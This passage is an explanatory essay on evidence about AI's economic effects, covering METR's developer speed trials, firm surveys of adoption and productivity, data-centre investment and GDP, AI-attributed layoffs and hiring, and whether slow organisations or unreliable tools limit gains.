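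By then METR had trouble finding people who would work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial shows a saving of 4%, but the saving on all ten is about 30%. But the developers may be wrong about which tasks AI speeds up, as they were in the first trial.

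METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from doing slow tasks by hand. Developers worked on other things while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, but very weak evidence of how large that speedup is.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the missing tasks and developers and, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, estimates a speedup of about 20%. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* notes that Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% gain in their own productivity, but such self-reports deserve little weight after the first trial.

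The change from slower to probably faster took less than a year, and ten of the developers took part in both trials. Better tools or more practice must explain most of the change, because their workplaces had little to reorganise.

Faster coding may bring little benefit to a company's customers. O'Reilly argues that writing code was never the main constraint. If coding takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a new feature, halving that time cuts the total by 15%. Instant coding would cut it by 30%, and any larger saving would have to come from faster decisions, reviews and releases.

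### What companies report

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely between surveys. Yotzov and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025, and a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations did. Their own figure of 69% of firms covers everything from robotics to machine learning, and only 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

Use is also light. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. If 1.5 hours with AI replaced three hours of ordinary work, that would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week. At that level of use, even an excellent tool should have only a small effect on the whole firm.

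The average reported gain in productivity was 0.29% over three years. If it all came from the 11% of firms that noticed any effect, those firms gained about 2.6% on average. The survey could understate a few very large gains, because it counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by another 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the US expected about 2.3%.

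Other surveys give much higher figures. Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains* reports that companies interviewed by Morgan Stanley estimated gains of 8.2% to 12.3% in a single year. Morgan Stanley asked companies in ten selected industry groups about the results of using AI, while Yotzov and colleagues tried to represent whole economies and included firms without AI. Companies may also have counted time saved on particular tasks, which is easier to notice than higher sales per employee.

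Baslandze and colleagues found that finance executives perceived larger productivity gains for 2025 than the roughly 0.6% implied by their own answers about revenue and employment. The perceived gains for 2025 roughly matched the revenue gains they expected in 2026, so the researchers suspect a delay like the J-curve. The METR trial suggests that people can feel faster while getting slower, so the executives may instead be overestimating their gains. Actual revenue for 2026 would help decide between these explanations.

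The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although the effects aren't clear in aggregate data. About 95% of those statements were about future gains, according to Monsanto's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. Monsanto also cites a survey in which 51% of chief information officers thought AI implementation was going too fast. These officers have to make AI work, so their view is some evidence against the idea that companies are merely timid.

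### Growth, revenue and jobs in late 2026

National statistics show a large AI boom, but it is mostly a boom in spending on AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building and equipping data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter. Companies' spending on them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but roughly three quarters of that extra spending went on imports. Including the rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%. These estimates leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are starting to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

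*Something feels weird about this economy* (Smith, 2026) puts US productivity growth at 2.5% to 3% a year since late 2023, compared with 1% to 2% in the late 2010s. But the biggest change was in manufacturing, where few people work with chatbots. Carollo and colleagues think the acceleration probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

Revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful. The economist Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and estimates that it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. If revenue doubled every year, it would reach $2 trillion in a little under three years. The shortfall shows that investors have bet on much wider use, but it doesn't show whether today's customers are satisfied.

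Even if customers benefit from AI, their gains might be hard to see in GDP. If all $300 billion came from Americans and each customer got back twice what they paid, the net gain would be about 0.9% of US GDP. The true benefit could be larger, because competition holds prices down. In a conversation published in *Bubbel Trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Furman points out that customers can easily switch from Claude to ChatGPT.

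Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Hiring could matter more. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. It attributes the shortfall to hires that companies never made, and suggests AI as a possible cause. UK firms that expect AI to reduce their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

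However, AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when few companies had done much with language models. More than 90% of firms in the four-country survey also said AI hadn't changed their employment. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic are plausible alternatives. AI may have had more effect on particular groups. Yotzov and colleagues cite a US payroll study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, but also a Danish study that found almost no effect on jobs or pay by 2024.

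### Slow organisations or unreliable tools?

Some of these patterns favour one explanation, and others are no help in choosing.

| Pattern | Slow organisations | Unreliable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who chose their own tasks were slower with AI in early 2025 | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Firms with younger directors use AI more, even within the same industry | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Firms that don't invest blame untrained staff | Good fit | Partial fit |
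| Firms that don't invest blame immature technology | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Many firms use AI, but few see higher productivity | Good fit | Good fit |
| White-collar employment has fallen since April 2023 | Poor fit | Poor fit |

The age of directors is useful evidence because a model is just as reliable when an older person runs the company. But large firms adopt AI more than small ones, which doesn't fit the common view that bureaucracy slows adoption. Larger firms can probably afford the specialists who make an unreliable tool usable.

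Organisations also have good reason to adopt unreliable tools slowly. A company can't remove the staff who check an agent's work until the agent rarely needs checking, so it pays for the agent and still pays most of its old costs. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that a new autonomy record wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. The companies' caution is reasonable, because the record was for a 50% success rate.

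Fast progress can be a reason to delay adopting AI. If a company spends a year building procedures around the weaknesses of today's models, the next models may make those procedures pointless. A company that waits for this reason will look slow in a survey, even if its managers understand AI well and expect a great deal from it.

Change may then come in bursts. Furman fears that companies will use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent by not rehiring afterwards. Years of apparently slow adoption would be followed by a sudden loss of jobs, even if the models had not improved at that moment.

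New companies are a better test than established ones because they have no procedures to protect. If organisations are the main obstacle, firms that use AI agents from the start should soon produce far more per worker than established competitors with the same models. If the tools are the obstacle, the new firms will have to hire people to check and correct the work, and their advantage will be small. The four-country survey can't show which is true because it leaves out new firms.
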